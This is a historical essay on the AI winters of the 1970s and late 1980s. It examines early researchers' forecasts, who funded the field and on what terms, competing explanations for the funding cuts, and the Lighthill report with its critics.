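# AI winters: overpromising, funding collapses, and whether AI safety is exposed to the same risk

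## What early AI researchers promised and who paid them

An AI winter is a period when funding for and interest in artificial intelligence research fall sharply. AI researchers introduced the phrase at a panel discussion in 1984, during a boom, to warn of what might follow. The conventional account lists two winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Not all historians accept the first. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh attributes the idea of a 1970s winter more to online summaries than to scholarly history, though he does not dispute the later one.

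The losses behind those dates came in separate episodes:

- **1966:** US agencies stop paying for machine translation after a scientific panel reports that it has little to show.
- **Early 1970s:** ARPA, the US defense research agency and the main early funder of AI (called DARPA from 1972), starts to demand military uses for the research it supports.
- **1973:** Britain's Science Research Council, which funds university science, publishes a hostile report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, and British support shrinks.
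- **Late 1980s:** DARPA cuts AI again, and companies lose faith in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task.
- **Early 1990s:** Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme begun in 1982 to build parallel computers for programs written as logical statements, comes to an end.

AI winters are usually blamed on overpromising, which means winning support with claims about results or dates that the work then fails to meet. If that explanation is right, the history is relevant to AI safety (the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems), because much of its funding depends on forecasts of rapid progress. But the explanation needs to be checked against what the first researchers said and what their funders asked of them.

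### Programs that search

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, quotes the proposal's premise that researchers could in principle describe learning, and every other part of intelligence, exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave outsiders a looser definition in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1983): AI "concerns performances that a person needs intelligence to do." He saw a flaw in this definition, because once a program could solve college calculus problems, those problems no longer seemed to need much intelligence.

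From 1955 to 1980 most leading AI researchers worked on symbolic programs. These programs store facts as strings of symbols and apply explicit rules to turn them into new strings, much as a student does algebra. A rival school trained networks of simulated neurons. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw created the first well-known symbolic program, the Logic Theorist, in 1956. It proved theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1957 Newell and Simon followed it with the General Problem Solver, which was meant to solve many kinds of puzzle with one method.

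That method was search. The program starts from a situation, lists the possible steps, lists the steps possible after each of those, and continues until some path reaches the goal. The number of paths grows rapidly with each step, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a chess player always has 30 legal moves. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means examining 30 × 30 = 900 positions. Four moves ahead means 810,000 positions, six means 729 million, and ten means about 590 trillion. A machine that checked a million positions a second, which no computer of 1960 could do, would take under a second to search four moves ahead, about twelve minutes for six, and nearly nineteen years for ten. A machine ten times as fast could not search even one move further in the same time, because each extra move multiplies the work by thirty.

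Researchers limited the search with heuristics, rules of thumb that are quick but fallible. If a heuristic discards all but the five most promising moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means examining only about ten million positions, which would take the same imaginary machine about ten seconds. But the heuristic will sometimes discard the winning move. A good heuristic for chess also doesn't help prove theorems, so each new domain needs new ones.

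The difficulty of scaling up is hard to see in small problems. Many programs of the 1960s worked in what Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, calls "toy" domains, such as games and aptitude-test puzzles, where the tree of possibilities stays small enough to search. This made it easy to think that the same program would handle bigger problems on a bigger computer. A 1982 *Fortune* article called this the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical intelligent machine. By then, theorists had described the difficulty mathematically. Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM* that researchers who applied the new theory of computational complexity to planning, game playing, learning and reasoning kept finding problems that were "NP-complete (or worse)". No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem without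 the work exploding as the cases get larger. Clever methods can still solve some cases, so this didn't prove AI impossible, but it made a single general breakthrough look much less likely.

### Who paid, and on what terms

The first funding was a small private grant of $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation for the Dartmouth workshop. After that, the money was mostly military. The Air Force paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist through its think tank, the RAND Corporation, and had also funded the RAND computer used for much of the programming. At MIT, Minsky and John McCarthy started in 1957 with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", which the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory granted them verbally.

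AI researchers had hardly any alternatives to military funding. Computers cost far more than a university department could spend on a speculative idea. IBM had sent people to Dartmouth and hired McCarthy for a time, but the National Research Council reports that the company's interest cooled and that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. The National Science Foundation, the civilian alternative, made few grants for computing research. AI also had no product whose sales could pay for the next project. Haigh adds that the early work was done in a handful of well-connected laboratories, and concludes that the field's health depended on persuading rich sponsors "that spectacular success was just around the corner."

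All of this was normal for the time. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, and AI received a tiny amount compared with projects like the SAGE air defense network. But unusually few people decided on AI's funding.

AI funding grew after ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962. The office made MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon) and, after McCarthy moved there in 1963, Stanford into the three main centres of AI. ARPA reportedly came to spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, gave AI roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, "with few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council.

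IPTO's first director was J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught at MIT. He picked people rather than projects. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes him recalling that ARPA's chief asset was "a series of good people running an office and a fantastic community." The office awarded grants without formal competitive review and did not require researchers to deliver anything in particular. Licklider funded MIT generously, went back there to run Project MAC on ARPA's money, and then returned to IPTO for a second term as director. Minsky recalled that Licklider's successors included recent former students of the MIT group, and that for a decade "we pursued without compromise the scientific directions we thought were best."

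The same informal funding system also produced time-sharing (many users on one computer at once), computer graphics and the beginnings of the Internet. Its weakness for researchers was that the money depended on a few officials who shared their outlook. AI spending was also hard to see from outside, because most of it sat inside larger budgets. That began to change in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over IPTO and gave AI its own budget lines. The agency then had to justify each line to the Defense Department and Congress, and researchers began writing interim reports.

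### The forecasts

The most famous predictions date from an after-dinner speech. On November 14, 1957, Simon addressed the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and the text appeared the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The economics blog Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts. "There are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", Simon told the audience, and he expected the range of problems they could handle to match the range of the human mind "in a visible future". He put no date on that. He did put a date, ten years, on four narrower claims:

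1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None had done so by 1967.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This is hard to score. Simon had already told his listeners that a competent judge found the music of a computer at the University of Illinois interesting.
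4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. The second half of that sentence leaves a lot of room.

The chess prediction failed by a wide margin, the theorem prediction also failed, and the other two are debatable. Contemporaries objected before 1967. The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* summarized his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge. Simon never took the predictions back. In an email exchange four decades later (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the equivalent position.

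In 1960 Simon went further, predicting that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." In another passage from that year, which Haigh quotes, he predicted that it would take "much less than 25 years" for organizations to have "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions". By 1985 both deadlines had passed, and no such machines existed or seemed close.

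Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, thinks the first of these sentences is less wild than it looks. Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of many old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was studying the risks of advanced AI. He notes that Simon also said people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service. This seems to be only a partial defense, because comparative advantage determines who does which job once costs are counted, and people would have one even if machines could do everything. Simon's remark therefore limits his forecast about employment but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

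The boldest quotation is also the least reliable. It comes from a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In the article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in "from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months, Minsky reportedly said, it would be a genius. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and asked for fifteen years instead.

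The later deadline, 1978, passed unmet. But Minsky denied the words as soon as he saw them in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that nobody had demonstrated the robot to Darrach because the team was switching computers at the time. The article also misspells Shakey's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky's own version of his 1970 views, that a machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, does not appear in writing before 1981. It is fairest to leave the quotation out of any list of Minsky's promises, but it still matters because millions of *Life* readers could have taken it for the field's official view.

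Minsky's undisputed forecasts are milder but still bold. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his contemporaries' lifetimes. In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The British mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

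### How typical the forecasts were

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, as is popularly remembered, but he also finds that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable. The collection of published forecasts he sorted contains only five from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to publish that view, so the predictions on record come mostly from people who liked making them.

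The best check on this bias is a 1972 survey in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Twenty years or less was the choice of 27 percent, while 32 percent chose between twenty and fifty years and 42 percent chose more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years. That figure is rough, since the form seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty, but it is much longer than Simon's. The public predictions were also shorter than the survey's median. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looked at six made before 1980 and found that every one gave a shorter wait than thirty years, the median for its whole collection.

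In 1972, just before the British and American cuts, most of the researchers surveyed did not expect human-level machines soon. But by then the field had had fifteen years to discover the combinatorial explosion, and the survey cannot show what the same people would have said in 1960.

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions as a whole resembled those that had already failed. AI Impacts points out that only short forecasts have had time to fail, so this resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems that forecasters have always made the same mistake. In 2010, a 1970 forecast of AI by 1990 could be marked wrong, but a 1970 forecast of AI by 2040 could not, so the failed forecasts overstate how optimistic people used to be.

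Some researchers were cautious at the time, including some close to the funding. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had met "with but qualified success". Two years before he began awarding ARPA's grants, Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980, and he acknowledged that it might take far longer. This suggests that Simon's ten-year deadlines had not convinced him, and his office did not ask for such deadlines in return for its grants.

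That fits poorly with Haigh's account of a field that depended on persuading sponsors that success was imminent, though both can be partly true. Simon and Minsky gave dates more freely than most researchers, but they also led two of the three laboratories that received most of the money, and their forecasts were the ones outsiders remembered.

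## Three explanations of the funding collapses

Funding fell after the boldest forecasts failed, but that doesn't show that the failures caused the cuts. The usual explanation is that AI researchers didn't deliver what they had promised, and their disappointed funders withdrew. A rival explanation is that funders had legal, budgetary or personal reasons to cut and used AI's disappointments as a justification. Haigh thinks there was no general collapse to explain, at least in the 1970s.

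### Broken promises

Yann LeCun, who used to run Facebook's AI research, said in an interview that AI went through several winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver" (quoted in Cummins, *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*). Menzies (2003) gives a similar account of the 1980s in *21st-Century AI*. Early successes with expert systems filled the AI conferences and set off a boom in start-ups, but expectations became unrealistic and the boom collapsed.

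The most detailed version came before the bust. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. In the transcript, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*, he asks the audience to imagine the following worst case, five years ahead:

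1. Strategic Computing, the programme DARPA had begun in 1983 to build intelligent machines for military use, collapses because its self-driving vehicles don't drive.
2. Japan's Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and the Japanese government immediately gets out of computing.
3. Every AI start-up fails.
4. Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other established companies lose interest.
5. There is a backlash, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI.
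6. Researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

Drew McDermott didn't think this "AI Winter" or a milder version of it was very likely. But he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public, which makes sense only if their own claims were a large part of the danger.

The fifth item, the backlash, needs explaining because it also hits researchers who promised nothing, whereas the first four are failures of particular projects and companies. Broken promises can therefore explain a winter only if disappointment spreads from the failed projects to the rest of the field. Roger Schank, another Yale researcher on the panel, suggested how this might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. These groups would produce less than expected, and the companies' presidents would then complain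 to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the specialists who ran DARPA's AI research. Schank thought the press and the general public hardly mattered.

Schank also offered himself as an example of overpromising. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them", he told the audience, adding that fifty might not be enough.

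Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening just as Drew McDermott had described it. This can't be literally true of the fifth item in McDermott's forecast, since Haigh also reports that Cyc, a very expensive attempt to encode everyday knowledge, continued into the 1990s and beyond. But McDermott predicted the general direction well.

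Two decades later, in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), the computer scientist James Hendler asked whether AI was headed for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now." His answer is consistent with blaming researchers' promises, which researchers can change, but also with blaming funders, whom researchers can lobby. The article's index terms include DARPA and two European Union research programmes as well as expert systems, so it fits neither explanation exclusively.

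### How a promise becomes a requirement

People often miss deadlines without losing their funding, so the broken-promises explanation needs a reason why funders would hold researchers to their promises. The sociology of expectations, which studies how beliefs about future technology affect present decisions, offers one. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) examined a research project at the company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. His central claim is that promises are "converted into requirements". At Akzo, expectations protected the project and shaped what its researchers had to work on.

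Later writers describe the process as a cycle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers make a broad promise, and it attracts interest and money.
2. The funder turns the promise into something specific, such as a milestone or a demonstration. In return the researchers get a protected space in which to work.
3. The funder compares progress with the milestone.
4. Both sides then strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, money follows, and the cycle begins again.

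DARPA won over Congress for Strategic Computing, for example, by promising direct military applications, and it chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. Anyone can see whether a vehicle follows the road, but there is no particular day on which a promise of intelligent machines can be said to have failed.

This account implies that researchers should lose funding over a missed prediction only if a funder had accepted it as a target. Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion passed in 1967, but ARPA had never asked him for a chess champion, and under Licklider it hardly asked for anything specific. AI researchers became much easier to hold to account once AI had its own budget lines. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that colleagues whose first promises to DARPA had been too optimistic felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more.

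The cycle doesn't have to end in collapse. Funders often tolerate a gap between promise and result, and lowering the promise is a common outcome. *A Sociology of Expectations*, whose main example is clinical biotechnology, claims only that failed expectations have "in some cases" badly damaged the credibility of professions and institutions. The cycle alone therefore doesn't explain why a particular disappointment leads to a funding cut.

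John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon raised the best objection on the 1984 panel: he doubted that disappointment leads to withdrawal. He considered four mistaken expectations a customer might have: that AI programs can do almost any task, that staff can learn to build them after a one-day tutorial, that every project will succeed, and that a successful program never makes mistakes. In each case, he thought the customer would realize the mistake and carry on, as long as some of the programs proved useful.

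Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the panel, had seen something similar in military purchasing. During his roughly three years at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, practically every computer development he looked at went over budget, arrived late or failed outright. The government kept buying because there were also key successes.

These are serious objections, but both depend on there being enough successes. When someone in the audience asked for examples, John McDermott could vouch for several programs at Digital Equipment Corporation, including his own R1, which configured customers' computer orders. He admitted that he didn't know how companies used the well-known systems elsewhere. Another listener warned that much of the big money for AI was going to companies that trained their staff with a book and a tutorial, and that these companies did have high expectations. McDermott's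 argument also seems weaker for a programme that a funder judges by one demonstration, because half of a self-driving vehicle isn't much use, while a customer can keep the half of an expert system that works.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected something in between, an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. He compared AI to biotechnology, where people had made incredible claims five years earlier and many companies had since gone back to solid research. He rejected the comparison with machine translation, which he thought had collapsed because it rested on too few ideas.

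### The funders' own reasons

Funders may also cut research for reasons that have little to do with its results. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 is the clearest American example. It restricted the military to research with a direct military use, and Haigh, who dates the legislation to 1973, attributes it to Vietnam-era worries that the military was gaining too much power over university research. No AI program had to fail for Congress to have that worry. (Results were not irrelevant, though, since a program that worked well would have found a military use more easily.)

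Haigh gives a more personal motive for the British report of 1973. He writes in Communications of the ACM that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If Haigh is right, the council wanted the cut before anyone had written down the criticisms that are supposed to have caused it. The historian Jon Agar has since reinterpreted the episode from the archives.

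In the late 1980s the pressure came partly from the federal deficit, which Congress tried to limit by law in 1985, and partly from new managers at DARPA. Haigh quotes Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who conclude in their history of Strategic Computing that DARPA's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turn to high-performance numerical computing. On this account, a competitor inside the same agency took AI's place. Haigh himself treats the causes as mixed, since several of the programme's projects disappointed and budget cuts "also contributed".

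Ohlander described an earlier loss of the same kind. Between 1970 and 1975 DARPA had paid several centres to work on programs that understand continuous speech. A questioner at the panel said that people had seen the project as a failure and that support for speech research had shrunk badly afterwards. Ohlander replied that the agency had "sacrificed" it to new things that people wanted to do, while most of the AI programme stayed intact. He had not been there and was repeating what others told him, so this is weak evidence about motives. He put the chance of this happening again at "nil", partly because the agency's head was so enthusiastic about Strategic Computing. But support that depends on the head of an agency can disappear when that person is replaced.

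A mathematician in the audience pointed out that his own field had been through a bust without making comparable promises. In the early 1960s American universities couldn't train enough mathematics PhDs, and by the late 1960s many new ones couldn't find a job in mathematics. "This happens in all fields", he said. The parallel isn't exact, because jobs collapsed rather than grants, but it shows that a field can go through a bust without overpromising.

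This explanation calls for caution because it suits the researchers. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a technology fails, the people who promoted it tend to blame a lack of money, too much legislation or an unready society rather than examine their own credibility. AI researchers who blame Congress or a hostile official may be right, but they would probably say the same thing if they were wrong. Funders have the opposite incentive, because an official who needs to save money or dislikes a particular laboratory looks better if the cut appears to be a scientific judgment.

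### No general collapse in the 1970s

Haigh's own argument is that the history reflects who wrote it. ARPA had only ever given its big, informal contracts to a few institutions, so its new strictness hurt them most. Their researchers and graduates were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, and so to decide what the field remembered. At the 1977 international AI conference, which had nearly a thousand registrants, three of the nine invited papers came from Simon and his former students. Haigh notes that insider histories of AI are organized around changes in government funding, which is how the past would have looked from the laboratories that depended on that money.

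Most AI researchers worked elsewhere by then. A newsletter of the field's main American society divided AI research into a few highly visible sites, many smaller groups, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. The society's membership almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, the supposed depth of the winter. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, after its use had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age.

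This is good evidence that interest in AI did not fall, and the usual definition of an AI winter requires both interest and funding to fall. It is much weaker evidence about funding. Joining a society costs little, and a field can gain members while it loses grants. ARPA was the field's main funder and gave most of its AI money to MIT and Stanford, so a cut to only a handful of laboratories could still have removed a large share of all AI funding. Haigh calls his two data sources a first step and doesn't claim to have measured funding.

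He accepts that a real winter began in the late 1980s, when the expert systems bubble burst, and that the slump lasted two decades. He adds that its effects may have differed outside Britain and the United States. In South Korea, for example, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Haigh (2025), in *History of artificial intelligence*, describes his planned book as a history of AI as a brand, and a brand can lose popularity faster than the research behind it. This also complicates his evidence for the later winter. Work on neural networks continued in those years under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so mentions of "artificial intelligence" would have fallen even if nobody had stopped working, much as Drew McDermott's sixth item implied.

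### Four tests

The explanations lead to different expectations about what the record of each episode should contain.

| Test | If broken promises caused the cuts | If the funders had their own reasons | If there was no general collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the cuts follow missed targets? | Yes, and the funder had accepted those targets | Cuts follow a new law, budget or manager | Perhaps, at a few laboratories |
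| Did they fall on the work that had promised most? | Yes | They fall on whatever the new rule or manager disfavours | They fall on the largest contracts, and smaller groups keep growing |
| Do the funders' own papers cite failure? | Yes, before the decision | Mostly afterwards, as justification | Either is possible |
| Was other research cut as well? | No, or much less | Yes, if the cause was a law or a deficit | Either is possible |

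None of these tests is decisive alone. Timing is the easiest to misread, because AI researchers had made so many forecasts that almost any cut came soon after a missed deadline. The more important question is whether the funder had adopted the target and knew it had been missed when it decided to cut funding. Private papers are better evidence of this than published ones, because an official who wants to justify a cut will mention failure in public whatever the real motive was.

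Comparing AI's cuts with cuts to other research can rule out a lot, but the comparison has to include the size of the cuts. If an agency cuts all of its research by a tenth and AI by half, the general shortage explains only a small part of AI's loss. The comparison also can't distinguish a quarrel over one laboratory from a broken promise, because both would leave other fields' funding unchanged.

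Different explanations can be right about different episodes, and Haigh already treats the 1970s and the 1980s differently in the two columns. More than one explanation can also be right about the same episode. A deficit may force an agency to cut spending without determining which programmes lose money, and an official who has to choose will find it easier to cut the one that has just missed its target.

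## The Lighthill report and the British cuts

University research on AI in Britain had one main funder, the Science Research Council (SRC), and two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, so a change of mind at the SRC could affect the whole field. In the usual story, the council asked an eminent outsider whether AI was living up to its promises, he said it wasn't, and the funding stopped.

### Why the council wanted a report

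Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had become a reader in surgical science, started Britain's longest-established AI group in an Edinburgh flat in 1963. Three years later it grew into a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. A large grant from the Science Research Council (SRC) paid for the department, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). Michie held the grant jointly with two recruits from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

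Of the three founders, Michie was looking for the design principles of intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use programs to study how people think. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, adds that the department's members competed for computer equipment and that Gregory's departure for Bristol in 1970 led to a dispute over who should do the administration. The university split the department into separate units under a steering committee, but the quarrels continued.

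Accounts differ on why the SRC stepped in. Jim Howe, who had taken over Gregory's group and saw the quarrels from inside, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council found out about the discord and responded by inviting James Lighthill to review the field. Bushell thinks the council also worried that British AI wasn't delivering the promised results, and that the council might have to pay for the expensive American computers that both Edinburgh and Sussex wanted. Lighthill's own introduction mentions only a growing number of grant applications. Haigh thinks the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie. These accounts could all be true, but only Bushell's remark about promised results supports the broken-promises explanation, and he doesn't say which promises the council had in mind.

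Brian Flowers, the head of the SRC, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, an authority on fluid dynamics and a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment. He claimed no expertise in AI and undertook only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and asking questions. According to his expenses, he worked 39 full days at £12.60 a day. He finished the report in July 1972, and the SRC published it early in 1973 with replies from four scientists.

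In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's and Michie's papers that the SRC had given Lighthill "a preliminary steer", so the report was less independent than it looked. This suggests that the council had doubts about AI before it received his criticisms. Agar's other main finding is that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He had once delayed a founding paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that he would be hard on research without an application, which makes it less likely that he wrote what he was told to write.

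### Lighthill's argument

Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the survey and the replies. Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories, A, B and C, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Category A is advanced automation. It aims to have machines do particular jobs, such as reading handwriting, translating, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical.
2. Category C is the use of computers to study the central nervous system. It aims to explain how people and animals see, remember, learn and use language.
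3. Both aims are clear and worthwhile. But A has more in common with control engineering and general computer science, and C with neurobiology and psychology, than they have with each other. If AI consisted only of A and C, nobody would need to treat it as one field.
4. AI is therefore a single field only if a third kind of work, category B, connects the other two. Lighthill let B stand both for "bridge" and for "building robots". His robots included any device or program that imitates a human skill without doing a useful job, so chess programs counted.
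5. Category B has contributed too little to A or C to justify itself, so the case for a unified field of AI fails.

Lighthill was disappointed with all three categories, but less so with A and C, which he thought had the mixture of successes and failures that is normal in science. In category A, for example, he praised DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments, but called the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted". He also compared AI with competing approaches such as conventional engineering, which had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft that regulators accepted only after evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

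Lighthill blamed the disappointments on one general cause, researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion, which gets worse as a program stores more knowledge. Programs escaped the explosion only when programmers supplied detailed human knowledge about a narrow subject. DENDRAL worked because it contained a great deal of chemistry. The best chess programs reached only the level of an English county club player, and Lighthill attributed most of that ability to the people who had written the rules for evaluating a position. He concluded that a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever".

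Lighthill acknowledged that it might be fairer to judge robotics by its achievements than by early expectations, but he compared it with those expectations anyway because, he said, some scientists were still making wild predictions. Respected researchers had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Michie's survey of the same year had found that most researchers expected a much longer wait, so Lighthill's correspondents were probably not typical. Lighthill knew that the published predictions went further than most researchers expected, and wrote that the failure of those predictions had embarrassed the majority.

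The program that most challenged Lighthill's argument was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. It could hold a typed conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It stacked the blocks on command, queried impossible or ambiguous commands, and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill added a postscript about it because Winograd's thesis had made some researchers optimistic again. He admired the work, but thought its main value lay in the psychology of language, which belonged to category C. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working on a much wider subject.

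Lighthill predicted that over the next 25 years A and C would move closer to their neighbouring fields, while B would lose prestige and then funding. He did not propose any particular cuts or give costed recommendations, and the published version of his report omits all his specific comments on British research.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected to the definition of category B. He said the B should stand for basic research, which seeks the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not a machine using them is economical or resembles a brain. Michie made the same objection with an analogy. The link between aircraft and bird flight is aerodynamics, not the wind tunnels that engineers build to test theories. He argued that robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence. John McCarthy, who by then led the AI laboratory at Stanford,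 wrote in his March 1974 review (SAILDART, 1974) that most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately", because Lighthill's categories had no place for their main scientific activity.

This objection seems right. Lighthill's fourth step assumes, without giving a reason, that category B can have value only through what it contributes to A and C. Pure mathematics would fail the same test for long periods. His categories also let him move successes out of B. Sutherland pointed out that SHRDLU depended on ten years of basic work, including the programming languages LISP and PLANNER, yet Lighthill counted its main benefit under C.

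But the objection only shows that B could have been worth funding. Its actual worth depended on whether general principles of intelligence existed and whether researchers were likely to find them soon, which nobody could settle in 1973. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who basically agreed with Lighthill, noted that AI researchers had proved at least one general result about searching with heuristics, but he doubted that there were many more to find. He also thought they claimed too much credit for their by-products, since several of the programming techniques that Sutherland listed were older than AI or had developed outside it.

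Lighthill's critics also disputed his use of the combinatorial explosion. Sutherland and McCarthy replied that AI researchers had always known about it and had developed heuristics to deal with it. This is a fair correction to Lighthill's history but a poor answer to his pessimism, because knowing about the problem didn't mean researchers could solve it. McCarthy conceded that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. Sutherland's better reply was that no one could yet say how far good heuristics would go. Lighthill reported a widespread view that no general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge would appear before the end of the century, and that prediction was correct.

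McCarthy was more convincing about the landing system. It worked because radio signals gave the aircraft its exact position and the runway was straight and clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip, which might have cows and potholes, would need a machine that could see and interpret a scene. Conventional engineering had succeeded by making the problem easier, so its success was little evidence of whether the harder problem deserved research.

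Michie also attacked Lighthill's methods. He said that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions and had listed their names only because he had read their work. He also implied that Lighthill hadn't asked to see the robots when he visited Edinburgh. If so, that was a serious omission in a report so critical of robotics, especially since by 1973 the Edinburgh robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Michie's criticism that the A, B and C classification was remote from the field's own thinking was weaker. Agar found that Michie's own survey of British computing, written for the SRC in the mid-1960s, contained a diagram with automation on one side, computer study of the nervous system on the other, and a "bridge" with a question mark between them. Lighthill's classification is so similar that Agar thinks he must have taken it from Michie's diagram,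 directly or indirectly.

British AI researchers were divided over the report. Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the same school as Michie, accepted most of it because he too valued AI mainly for what it revealed about human thought. His only stated disagreement was that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software, although he also had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research. Even Sutherland thought there was little first-class basic AI in Britain. He judged much of it about seven years behind the three main American laboratories and advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million. Instead, he wanted the SRC to send students to the United States, buy a compatible American computer and support the few promising people for five to seven years. Michie disputed this assessment and cited a favourable one by an American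 visitor. Sutherland and Michie worked at the two universities competing for the SRC's money, so there is reason to be cautious about both opinions.

Needham, the scientist who agreed most openly with Lighthill's conclusions, opposed a general cut. He advised the council that it would be "disastrous" to stop supporting AI and equally disastrous to give it privileged access to money. He thought the label covered too many different activities for a single policy to make sense.

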